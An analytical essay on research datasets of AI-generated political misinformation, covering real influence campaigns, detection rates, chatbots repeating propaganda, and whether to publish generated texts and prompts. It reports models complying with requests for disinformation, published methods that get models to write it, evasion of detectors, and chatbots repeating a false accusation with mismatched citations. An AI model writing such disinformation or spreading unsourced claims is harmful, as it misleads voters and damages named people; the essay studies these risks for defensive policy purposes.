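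Propaganda needs readers as well as text. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They compared propagandists to spammers, who can write emails for almost nothing but struggle to find the tiny fraction of people who will fall for a scam.

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes this argument more fully. Misinformation is already abundant and usually free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. Most of it is consumed by a small, active group of people who tend to be strongly partisan or distrust institutions. They go looking for misinformation and can already find as much as they want. More supply therefore changes little, especially as people's attention is limited. If 500 new posts about Tarnwick's library appear tomorrow, residents will not spend longer on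 their phones to read them.

Simon and colleagues argue that better-written misinformation would not change much either, because most people would never see it. AI can also improve reliable news, which has a far larger audience. They cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation.

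That estimate is an average over everyone, so it can miss a concentrated effort. A few dozen posts could dominate an online group for Tarnwick residents in the week before a council election, when the town's only reporter is busy. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They can't rule out a larger effect elsewhere, though they note that AI might do more good in those places too.

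Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* questions whether writing can be separated from distribution. Platforms decide what to show partly by filtering text, so a model that writes more authentic-sounding posts could get more of them past the filters. The essay notes that large companies also check internet addresses and account behaviour. Smaller platforms, according to the essay, will probably have more trouble.

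Cheap text could plausibly do harm even if it persuades no one (experiments have measured persuasion mostly for longer texts), because it could take up fact-checkers' time. Fact-checkers have to decide quickly what to check. An article full of specific claims, attributed to a government agency and dangerous if believed, looks urgent, and checking it takes time away from other work. Propagandists could exploit this by sending out many articles that are hard to verify or refute, and the VEX-Bench figures suggest that each would cost them about a cent.

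Fact-checkers consider more than a claim's text when they choose what to check. PolitiFact asks whether people would wonder about a statement, which depends partly on how widely it has spread, and VEX-Bench's five dimensions leave out reach. A flood of generated articles would therefore waste little of fact-checkers' time unless the articles reached people. Rewording a claim 100 times also wouldn't create 100 investigations if software such as Choi and Ferrara's can match the versions to one existing fact-check. The matching would work less well for claims that mislead by leaving out facts, because each version may leave out different ones.

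Models' ability to write in many languages is a stronger reason for concern. A foreign operator once needed fluent writers for every country, but a model can now do that writing for half a cent per text. Many languages have few fact-checkers, and the detectors and safety training for those languages may be weaker. AI-TRAITS supports the first part of this argument, since its models wrote in four languages. But Leite and colleagues found that Russian personas triggered more refusals than the others in every model except Mistral, so models don't always refuse less outside English. All four are also major languages, so the dataset offers little evidence about smaller languages with few fact-checkers.

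### What real campaigns have done with AI

Early evidence supported the people who stressed distribution. In a May 2024 interview, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that the covert campaigns the company had disrupted all mixed AI-generated content with other material (Michigan Public, 2024). AI helped them write more and translate better, he said, but they still struggled to reach people in a credible way.

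OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that propagandists and scammers still typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. An institute with an impressive name can help get people to listen, which generated text doesn't do by itself.

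NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the most informative case, from October. OpenAI found that campaigns reached more people by placing stories in established news outlets than by using fake social media accounts. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. In their widest-reaching effort, they impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into organising events about Ukraine. A Polish news report on one event then drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. AI-generated material made up a minority of the Russian work. The operators also claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are a poor measure of their success.

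The Iranian operation is harder to fit into the distribution argument, because better writing helped it get distribution. Its operators invented seven authors, used AI to pitch and polish long articles under their names, and got almost 100 published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. At least one of the outlets lets anyone post in its community section without review, so the total overstates how often the articles fooled an editor. But another, the Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

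This case changes the argument about marginal risk less than it might seem to. The operators needed new articles about a current war, in a particular house style, with a pitch to each editor. They already had a model that could write these well, and a file of old false claims would have been almost useless to them.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), published by Bloomberg before the November 2026 midterms, reported that all three countries were using AI in influence campaigns. Anthropic had disabled accounts that used its model Claude to create and distribute editorial content for Russian state media, including fabricated claims about Moldova's president before that country's 2025 elections. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, was most concerned about AI agents that could run a whole campaign, from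 research to distribution. If such agents work well, the claim that AI helps only with writing will be out of date.

The defences had meanwhile weakened, and the same amount of generated text can do more damage when fewer people are looking for it. The Trump administration had closed government programmes against foreign influence, including an FBI task force, arguing that they curtailed free speech. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

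American campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger scale. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending was more than 3,000 times its level in the 2024 cycle, and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million was the cost of showing the ads to people. At half a cent each, the same money would buy about 37 billion AI-TRAITS texts, so saving a few thousand dollars by downloading a dataset would make little difference to a campaign.

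After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns still had a lot to learn about using AI. The party that bought most of the ads lost heavily, but that is weak evidence that the ads failed, because it might have lost by more without them.

None of the 2026 campaigns in the NPR and Bloomberg reports is known to have used a research dataset. Their operators wrote with commercial chatbots. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because AI companies detect misuse by watching their own products, and someone who copied posts from a downloaded dataset would never appear in their logs. Researchers could look for such copying by comparing the posts that platforms remove with the texts in public datasets. Exact matches would be easy to find, and no one would have to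 guess whether a machine wrote the post.

### How much disinformation is machine-written

Company reports cover only the campaigns that companies catch. For *Beyond Speculation* (2025), Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran two detectors of machine-written text on a large multilingual collection of social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. The share of posts that the detectors identified with high confidence as machine-written rose from 0.93 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to 1.85 percent in 2023 and 2.15 percent in 2024 through March.

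Macko and colleagues argue that at least 93 percent of the flagged posts were machine-written, because the detectors had that precision on test sets. But machines had written between half and nearly nine-tenths of the texts in those sets. When machine-written posts are rare, even a few false alarms among the many human posts make up a large share of the flagged posts.

On the test set of social media posts, the detectors caught 49.9 percent of machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 1.08 percent of human ones. If *p* is the true share of machine-written posts, the share they flag should be

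$$0.499p + 0.0108(1-p)$$

Setting this equal to the 1.85 percent in 2023 gives a *p* of about 1.6 percent. Only about 43 percent of the flagged posts would then be machine-written. For 2024, *p* is about 2.2 percent. These estimates of the true share are close to the published figures because the posts the detectors miss roughly cancel their false alarms. The error rates could easily differ on real fact-checked posts, so "around 2 percent by early 2024" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Another of the team's methods gave a range of 1.5 to 15 percent for 2023.

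In a collection of news articles about US elections, the detectors flagged 3.27 percent of the fake articles and 2.61 percent of the real ones as machine-written. Macko and colleagues accept that their results don't show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate writing. Some of the machine-written posts may be sincere ones that somebody translated or tidied up with a language model.

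Among fact-checked posts, the rate was highest in Polish, at 4.7 percent, followed by French at 4.2 percent. In a separate collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the detectors flagged more than 10 percent of the French posts but under 0.5 percent of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. These results give little support to the fear that machine-written propaganda is concentrated in neglected languages, but they aren't a fair test of it. The comparison of fact-checked posts covered only languages with at least 1,000 examples, which excludes the most neglected ones. One of the two detectors also raised so many false alarms in Arabic that the team ignored its confident positive results there, so the method could miss more machine-written text in Arabic.

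These figures are old for this field. Models have improved much since early 2024, and a detector trained on earlier models may miss text from newer ones. In a sample of election posts on X, the flagged share rose from 0.44 percent early in 2024 to 2.39 percent in the first days of November, so the rate could already change quickly. Running the same method on posts from 2026 would be more useful than arguing over the old numbers.

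### Generated claims that people quote as real

A dataset could mislead people even if no propagandist uses it. Suppose a row in a file like MPCG's contains the Tarnwick candidate's name, a real claim the candidate made about library visits, and a new claim that a model wrote while playing an Orchard supporter. A student searching the file for quotations might copy the new claim and credit it to the candidate. The veracity label wouldn't prevent this, because it indicates whether the claim is true, not whether anyone said it. A generated claim labeled True could be especially easy to quote by mistake.

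The articles in VEX-Bench may pose a greater risk of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that the invented articles mixed real sources, mostly institutions such as the Federal Reserve, with invented ones, mostly people and contact details. Outside the dataset, such an article looks like a report of a statement by a named official at a real agency. Each model also reused a few invented names for its experts, which might help someone trace an article back to the model that wrote it.

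A single careless person could misquote a text from the datasets, and the Iranian operation showed that real outlets will publish articles by authors who don't exist. The people most likely to open a research dataset know what it contains, but the danger increases when somebody copies the texts to another site without the dataset's description.

### Search results and training data

Chatbots can also pick up false claims from the web, either when developers train them on its text or when they search it to answer a question.

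In October 2026, a probably AI-generated video made a false accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. Jessica Brandt described what followed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. The candidate won the election, though some people may still have believed the story.

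Brandt attributes this to a data void, a subject on which little authoritative information exists yet. A new accusation spreads before reporters have had time to investigate it, so the search tool finds mostly the accusation. She doubts that the Russia-linked group behind the video was targeting chatbots.

Other researchers think that some groups do target chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a claim by NewsGuard, which monitors online falsehoods, that a Moscow-based network called Pravda publishes false stories mainly to influence chatbots. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published tests in which chatbots cited a Russian propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, according to Drozdiak. The tests don't show how often ordinary political answers contain propaganda. Euronews (2026) explains that the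 researchers took 50 narratives from ten articles by one fake human rights organisation. Few reputable sites are likely to discuss stories that obscure.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested four chatbots on questions about the war in Ukraine in several languages. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in German and French. With so few answers, a difference of three could be due to chance.

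Chatbots do better with famous falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against well-known election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video.

MPCG's seeds are claims that PolitiFact has already checked, so a search tool that finds one of the generated versions can usually find the fact-check too. VEX-Bench's invented articles are riskier because they may contain details that no reputable source has discussed. If someone posted one as an ordinary web page, a search for its invented expert might return nothing else. A large compressed download is much less likely to turn up in a chatbot's search.

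The datasets contain too little text to matter much to training data overall. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models produce about 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a week. If the texts in AI-TRAITS averaged 300 words, the entire dataset would equal less than a minute of that output.

For an obscure story, though, the number of texts about that story matters more than the total. Leite and colleagues' 1.6 million texts cover only 324 false narratives, which leaves about 4,000 versions of each after refusals are excluded. A developer who added the whole dataset to a training collection could easily include more versions of a false story than reliable articles about it. Macko and colleagues warn that this kind of pollution can cause factual errors in newer models. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment gives some support to this warning, since models trained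 on misleading posts repeated the story.

Labeling a story as false might not stop a model from learning it as fact. Datasets usually store the text in one column and the rating in another, so a program that collects only the text loses the rating. Even when the two stay together, a model could learn the story from thousands of detailed versions and learn little from the repeated word "False". Researchers can test this by inventing a story, so that it can't already be in the model's training data, and training one copy of the model on the story alone, one on the story with a label beside it, and one on the story with a correction in every paragraph. They then ask each copy about the story without mentioning the label. If only the third copy identifies the story as false, a column of ratings is not enough protection.

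## What researchers publish and what they hold back

Generated texts can reach search results and training data only if someone outside the project obtains them. Researchers therefore have to choose what outsiders can download, and MPCG, PerDisNews, AI-TRAITS and VEX-Bench each made a different choice.

Two datasets without machine-written text are useful for comparison. FEVER, whose claims people wrote from Wikipedia, has been public since 2018, including the claims that were deliberately false. *EUvsDisinfo* (2024) covers real pro-Kremlin disinformation in news articles. Its makers don't distribute the full dataset, citing copyright and liability, but they provide links to the articles and software to fetch them.

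| Dataset | Position as of | The texts | The means of making more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPCG | November 2025 | Withheld | Prompts and generation code public |
| PerDisNews | July 2025 | On request, for non-commercial research, no re-sharing | Prompts and generation code withheld |
| AI-TRAITS | October 2025 | On request, for research on safe and responsible AI, no redistribution or commercial use | Prompt structures documented |
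| VEX-Bench | September 2026 | "Controlled" release promised | Code public, sample prompts printed |
| EUvsDisinfo | January 2024 | Links to the originals | Collection software public |
| FEVER | 2018 | Public | Not applicable (people wrote the claims) |

Some researchers promise restricted access to their materials without giving all the details needed to get it. Leite and colleagues offered AI-TRAITS to approved researchers, but the October 2025 version of their paper still had "TBA" in place of the link. Huang and colleagues wrote that they would release VEX-Bench's evaluation materials "in a controlled form" and disguise any contact details, but they did not say who would qualify for access.

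### Opposite choices about the same risk

Chong and colleagues withheld MPCG's claims because they worried that people might misuse them or mistake them for real statements. They published the code and configuration so that other researchers could repeat the method "under controlled settings". This makes sense if the claims themselves are the main hazard.

*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* considers releasing either the PerDisNews texts without the prompts or the prompts without the texts. It rejects the second option, judging the prompts more dangerous. It argues that an effective prompt would let someone produce disinformation on many subjects with minimal effort.

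To make the articles safer to share, the researchers also searched them for names and other personal details, anonymised sensitive passages, and planned to include a contact address for people or groups with complaints.

Both teams could be right about their own material. MPCG's claims are based on real statements, often by named politicians, so a careless reader could easily attribute one to the wrong person. PerDisNews has six general narratives and seven broad audiences. But each team also assumed something about what a propagandist would want, and that assumption is easier to test.

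### Whether withholding the claims works

Publishing the code but withholding the texts inconveniences researchers far more than propagandists. A researcher who suspects that MPCG's labelling model got a claim wrong needs that exact claim, whereas someone who wants to attack Tarnwick's mayor can use almost any sentence that makes her look bad.

Generating and labelling all 10,170 claims took Chong and colleagues about two days on an A100, a data-centre chip that anyone can rent. At two dollars an hour, that would cost about $100, and a propagandist could spend less by skipping the labelling. The writing model is free to download, and PolitiFact's articles are on the open web. Public code can also be used outside "controlled settings".

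The code almost certainly won't reproduce the same claims, though. Language models usually vary their wording from run to run, OpenAI can retire the model that split the articles, and PolitiFact can correct an article after publication. If a second team ran the code and DeBERTa large scored 45 on the first round instead of 36, the team couldn't tell whether its claims were easier, its labels were better or the first result was due to chance.

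The best reason to want the original file is to check MPCG's labels, which are in doubt. At the moment, only Chong and colleagues can have fact-checkers rate a sample of the claims or compare the labels by persona and party.

EUvsDisinfo has a milder version of this problem. Its software fetches specific articles instead of writing new ones, but its makers warn that some may have changed or disappeared. Two teams that rebuild the dataset a year apart could therefore get different data.

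The remaining argument for withholding MPCG's claims is that someone could accidentally spread them as real. A student who found one online might quote it without realizing that a model wrote it, while anyone who runs the code knows that a model generated the results. This is a decent argument for a dataset about real politicians. Replacing the names would address much of it, although the team would have to make the same replacements in the evidence.

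### Whether withholding the prompts works

The PerDisNews premise is stronger in principle. Someone can use a prompt on this week's news, while the articles cover only six narratives that were already familiar in 2024. Huang and colleagues tried six published methods of requesting misinformation on seven recent models, and the models rarely refused requests made with some of them. Published methods can evidently keep working on newer models than the ones researchers first tried them on, which gives the premise some support.

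However, the withheld PerDisNews prompts would probably be of little use to someone seeking to misuse them. According to an LLM judge, Gemma 2 refused about two-thirds of the requests, but none of the other five models refused more than 7 percent. If nearly every model accepts a request, knowing its exact wording gives little advantage. The paper also gives the narratives, audience descriptions, models and model settings.

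Because the PerDisNews team withheld its prompts, nobody else can put the same requests to a 2026 model and find out whether it refuses more often, even though the team's main recommendation was that developers improve their safety filters. Huang and colleagues could test newer models against older methods only because other teams had described those methods. The PerDisNews team could have reduced this problem by giving its prompts privately to the companies whose models complied.

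### The argument for publishing everything

The first argument for open release is that it makes replication easier. Researchers make mistakes, and other people find them faster when they have the data. Because FEVER was public, Pan and colleagues could show that a detector trained on generated claims performed less well than one trained on human-written claims. A similar result from a private dataset would have been much harder to check.

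A planned replication doesn't require publishing the file, since giving it to a few independent teams would be enough. But useful criticism often comes from someone the original team would never have thought to invite, such as a local reporter who recognises that a claim labelled True is wrong.

Supporters also expect open data to produce better detectors, but this premise is weaker. Shared data lets teams compare their detectors on the same claims, but its errors can affect every detector trained on it. If only 60 percent of a dataset's labels are right, publishing it could harm detector research more than elections. Propagandists could also train a copy of a detector on the public data and reword their posts until the copy no longer flagged them. They can already test wording by posting and watching what a platform removes, though that is slower and may get their accounts banned.

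The argument depends most on the premise that publication adds little to what propagandists can already do. This seems right for texts that cost half a cent each. Experience with language models also suggests that withholding work has little lasting effect when others can reproduce it. In 2019, OpenAI at first held back the largest version of GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Within months, two master's students at Brown University had built and released a replica.

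The best objection to publishing these datasets is that publication can't be undone if estimates of the risk change. If chatbots eventually refuse almost every request for political falsehoods, a dataset that seems redundant now could become valuable. But people who have downloaded one of today's open-weight models will still be able to generate new texts about current events, which would be more useful to them than an archive from 2024.

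Every public copy of the texts makes it more likely that, by accident, someone will quote a generated claim or a company will train a model on it. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing "generated for research" into each text, distributing the texts only in a compressed archive, and adding a unique string of characters that developers can use to filter them out. These measures depend on other people's cooperation, so they work better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

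### The argument for a gate

It is doubtful that a research team running a gated release can reliably tell good applicants from bad ones. A small team has few ways to check an applicant beyond a university email address and a description of the project. The Iranian operation invented seven authors, and a fake doctoral student would presumably be no harder to invent.

Sharing a file only with approved applicants assumes that they will keep it to themselves. If each of 200 recipients independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 percent. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked even though the company had offered it only to approved researchers. A team could trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, but it couldn't undo the leak.

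These objections are not decisive, because restricting access is better at preventing accidents than at stopping a government's propaganda department, which can write its own texts. Restricted access keeps the texts out of search engines and automatic collections of training data, and ensures that everyone who receives them has read a description of what they are. For preventing accidents, the ban on redistribution in the terms for PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS is more important than the vetting.

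Unequal access is harder to justify. Leite and colleagues restrict AI-TRAITS to researchers working on the safety, transparency and responsible development of language models. A fact-checker at a Hindi newspaper could use the Hindi texts but might not qualify. The terms of both datasets also prohibit commercial use. This keeps out marketing firms, but it could also keep out social media companies that want to test their detectors, and those companies are the ones that can remove real propaganda.

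Decisions about who can see withheld material would be fairer if reviewers judged the proposed use instead of the applicant's job. Researchers change jobs and stop answering old email addresses, so requests should go to an organisation likely to exist in ten years. A university library or data archive could handle them and publish how many it had accepted and refused, which would at least show whether anyone was given access.

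### The argument for not generating the texts

Some people would prefer that researchers never made the texts, in part because false political claims can harm even the people working on a project. The PerDisNews researchers rated articles themselves partly because hiring a large group of non-experts would have exposed more people to harmful material. They scheduled breaks for the five raters and gave them guidelines on wellbeing.

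Another reason is that research often doesn't need the texts, or needs far fewer. A test of refusals can record whether the model complied and then delete the reply. AI-TRAITS contains 1.6 million texts about 324 narratives. With a tenth as many independent texts, the margin of error on an overall compliance rate near 80 percent would still be only about 0.2 percentage points. The limited number of narratives adds more uncertainty than that, and generating more versions of each one can't reduce it. Comparing individual personas does require more texts, but the comparisons involving far-right 12-year-olds were probably not urgent.

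Researchers can test detectors on real claims instead of model-written ones. Real claims are better evidence of what propagandists write, and collecting them adds no new falsehoods. But fact-checkers find only some of them, and the published verdicts may already be in a detector's training data.

Refusing to generate any misinformation would go too far, however, because researchers can't find out what a new model will write for a propagandist without asking it to write some. If they stopped asking, companies and propagandists would still know the answer, but the public wouldn't. This justifies testing each important new model, but not keeping every reply or generating ten texts where one would do.

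As a compromise, a team can write a fictional town's budget, repair contracts and visitor counts, then have a model produce misleading claims from them. Nobody can use the results against a real mayor, and no detector can have memorised the fact-check. People would still have to check the labels, because Chung and colleagues found that a model often fails to write the kind of claim it was asked for. Such a dataset also couldn't show how a model treats real parties and politicians. But for studying omission, it would be about as good as PolitiFact's archive and much safer to publish.

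### A review process from biology

Biologists have argued for decades about research that could help or harm people. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) suggest adapting the framework that came out of those arguments, known as "dual use research of concern". Under it, research deserves special scrutiny if its results could reasonably threaten public health, national security or several other interests.

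Grinbaum and Adomaitis trace the debate back to the Manhattan Project and to a 1975 conference that proposed a moratorium on genetic engineering. Its current phase in biology began with experiments on influenza. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. They described their motive as "historical curiosity", but during revision they added that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. In 2012, other scientists reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, again citing public health. Restrictions on publishing that work lasted only a few months, but a freeze on US federal funding for such experiments lasted until 2017, when the government introduced a framework for reviewing them.

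The 2005 episode is a warning for reviewers of misinformation research. In almost every paper in the field, researchers say that their dataset will help build better detectors or safer models. That claim is easy to make, so a reviewer should ask which detector the data would improve and how anyone would know.

A US advisory board on biosecurity listed seven kinds of experiment to watch for, including those that make a biological agent more harmful, help it evade detection or extend the range of hosts it can infect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis translate all seven for language models. For example, they compare a wider host range to the falling cost of building and using models, because lower costs allow more people to misuse them.

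They apply the list to research on models, but it could also be applied to datasets. MPCG would meet the criterion of helping claims evade detection, since detectors do so badly on its output. AI-TRAITS would meet the criterion of widening the range of hosts, since it adapts each false story to 150 audiences. Even a dataset about an invented town could meet both criteria, which suggests that the list is useful for starting a review but not for deciding its outcome.

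Grinbaum and Adomaitis recognise that the mere possibility of harm isn't enough. They point out that kitchen knives are used in many crimes, yet nobody holds the manufacturer responsible. One criterion they discuss is a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. None of the four datasets clearly meets it, because a propagandist could produce similar texts cheaply.

The comparison with viruses is flawed in several ways. A virus copies itself, while a false post spreads only if people or their software pass it on. Few laboratories can engineer a virus, so delaying publication could keep the method from dangerous people for years, whereas anyone with a chatbot can ask for a misleading claim. Biologists keep the virus in a secure laboratory and debate whether to publish the method, while Chong and colleagues withheld their sample of misinformation but published their method.

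Even in biology, the framework gave scientists little idea of what to do, because the advisory board's guidelines asked them to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Experts also disagreed about how useful the riskiest experiments were. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that the framework relies on control over government funding, while private companies pay for most work on large language models. They also expect rules for these models to lack force, because the models are getting easier to build and a rule in one country may not prevent misuse in another.

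The funding problem hardly applies to these four datasets, because public money from Singapore, the European Union, Slovakia, Britain or Australia helped pay for each of them. A funder could ask for a release plan before awarding a grant, while the team can still decide to generate less misinformation. Review would therefore be easier to enforce for academic datasets than for the commercial models that Grinbaum and Adomaitis mostly had in mind, although those models could do much more harm.

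### Rules that already apply

MPCG appeared at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology that required every submission to include a form about responsible research. Chong, Tang and Tung answered yes on their paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) when asked whether they had discussed potential risks, and pointed to their ethics section. The question is useful because it makes researchers write something down. But a team can answer yes whatever it chooses to release, so the answer isn't evidence that anyone else agreed with that choice.

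Ethics boards can review plans for publishing research materials if researchers ask them to. The PerDisNews team's institutional board approved its publication plan as well as the study's ethical analysis. Huang and colleagues had approvals from two universities for the activities behind their human review, one for a project on fact-checking synthetic media and the other for a study of rural Australians' experiences of climate change and climate policy. Such boards mainly protect research participants, so their approval doesn't necessarily mean that they considered what strangers might do with the data.

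Model providers' terms of service also constrain this research. Leite and colleagues report that they followed the terms of the commercial models they used, and the PerDisNews team reports something similar. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have shut down accounts that took part in influence operations. Each commercial model in AI-TRAITS was asked for an average of 200,000 false political stories, and a research account requesting that many must look similar to those accounts to the provider. A formal exemption for researchers would be clearer than leaving every team to interpret the terms, and providers could also use it to collect the prompts that worked.

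Copyright may restrict parts of a dataset that nobody considers dangerous. Chong and colleagues acknowledge PolitiFact's terms of use and say they collected its articles only for non-commercial academic research. Checking a label in MPCG requires both the claim and the evidence, which comes from those articles. If the team released its claims, it might still have to link to the articles instead of including their text, as EUvsDisinfo did.

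Grinbaum and Adomaitis described the European Union's AI Act in 2023, when it was still a proposal. They wrote that it placed duties on general-purpose models, including openly accessible ones, and otherwise covered AI systems as marketable products. A file of sentences is neither a model nor an AI product, so on their description the law applies more to the company whose model wrote the claims than to the researchers who publish them.

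### What each position would release

A research team might have 300 fact-checks of real council elections and plan to have a model write 6,000 misleading claims from them in partisan voices. Many would name sitting councillors. Professional fact-checkers would label 500 of the claims by hand.

| Material | Open release | Gated release | No generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | All 6,000, with councillors' names replaced | All 6,000, for approved applicants only | Links to real misleading claims from past campaigns |
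| Human labels | Public | Supplied with the claims | Public, for the real claims |
| Prompts and code | Public | For approved researchers and the model's developer | Software for collecting the real claims |
| Evidence | Links to the fact-checks | Links to the fact-checks | Links to the fact-checks |

The 500 labelled claims would be the most valuable part for researchers, because someone qualified has read every one. A propagandist could generate 500 similar claims for about $2.50. With the names replaced in both the claims and the evidence, there is a strong case for publishing them openly.

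Publishing the other 5,500 claims is harder to justify. If only a model has labelled them, they are a poor test of a detector. They also contain most of the material that someone could misquote. The team could give access only to people who want to label more of them, or avoid the problem by generating only as many claims as its fact-checkers can read.

Whether to publish the prompts should depend on what they do. If an ordinary request gets the same result, the team may as well print them. If the prompts work on models that normally refuse, the team could do what security researchers do when they find a software flaw, and give the developer a few months to respond before publishing. That delay would help only with models that run on a company's own servers, not with downloaded copies of an open-weight model.
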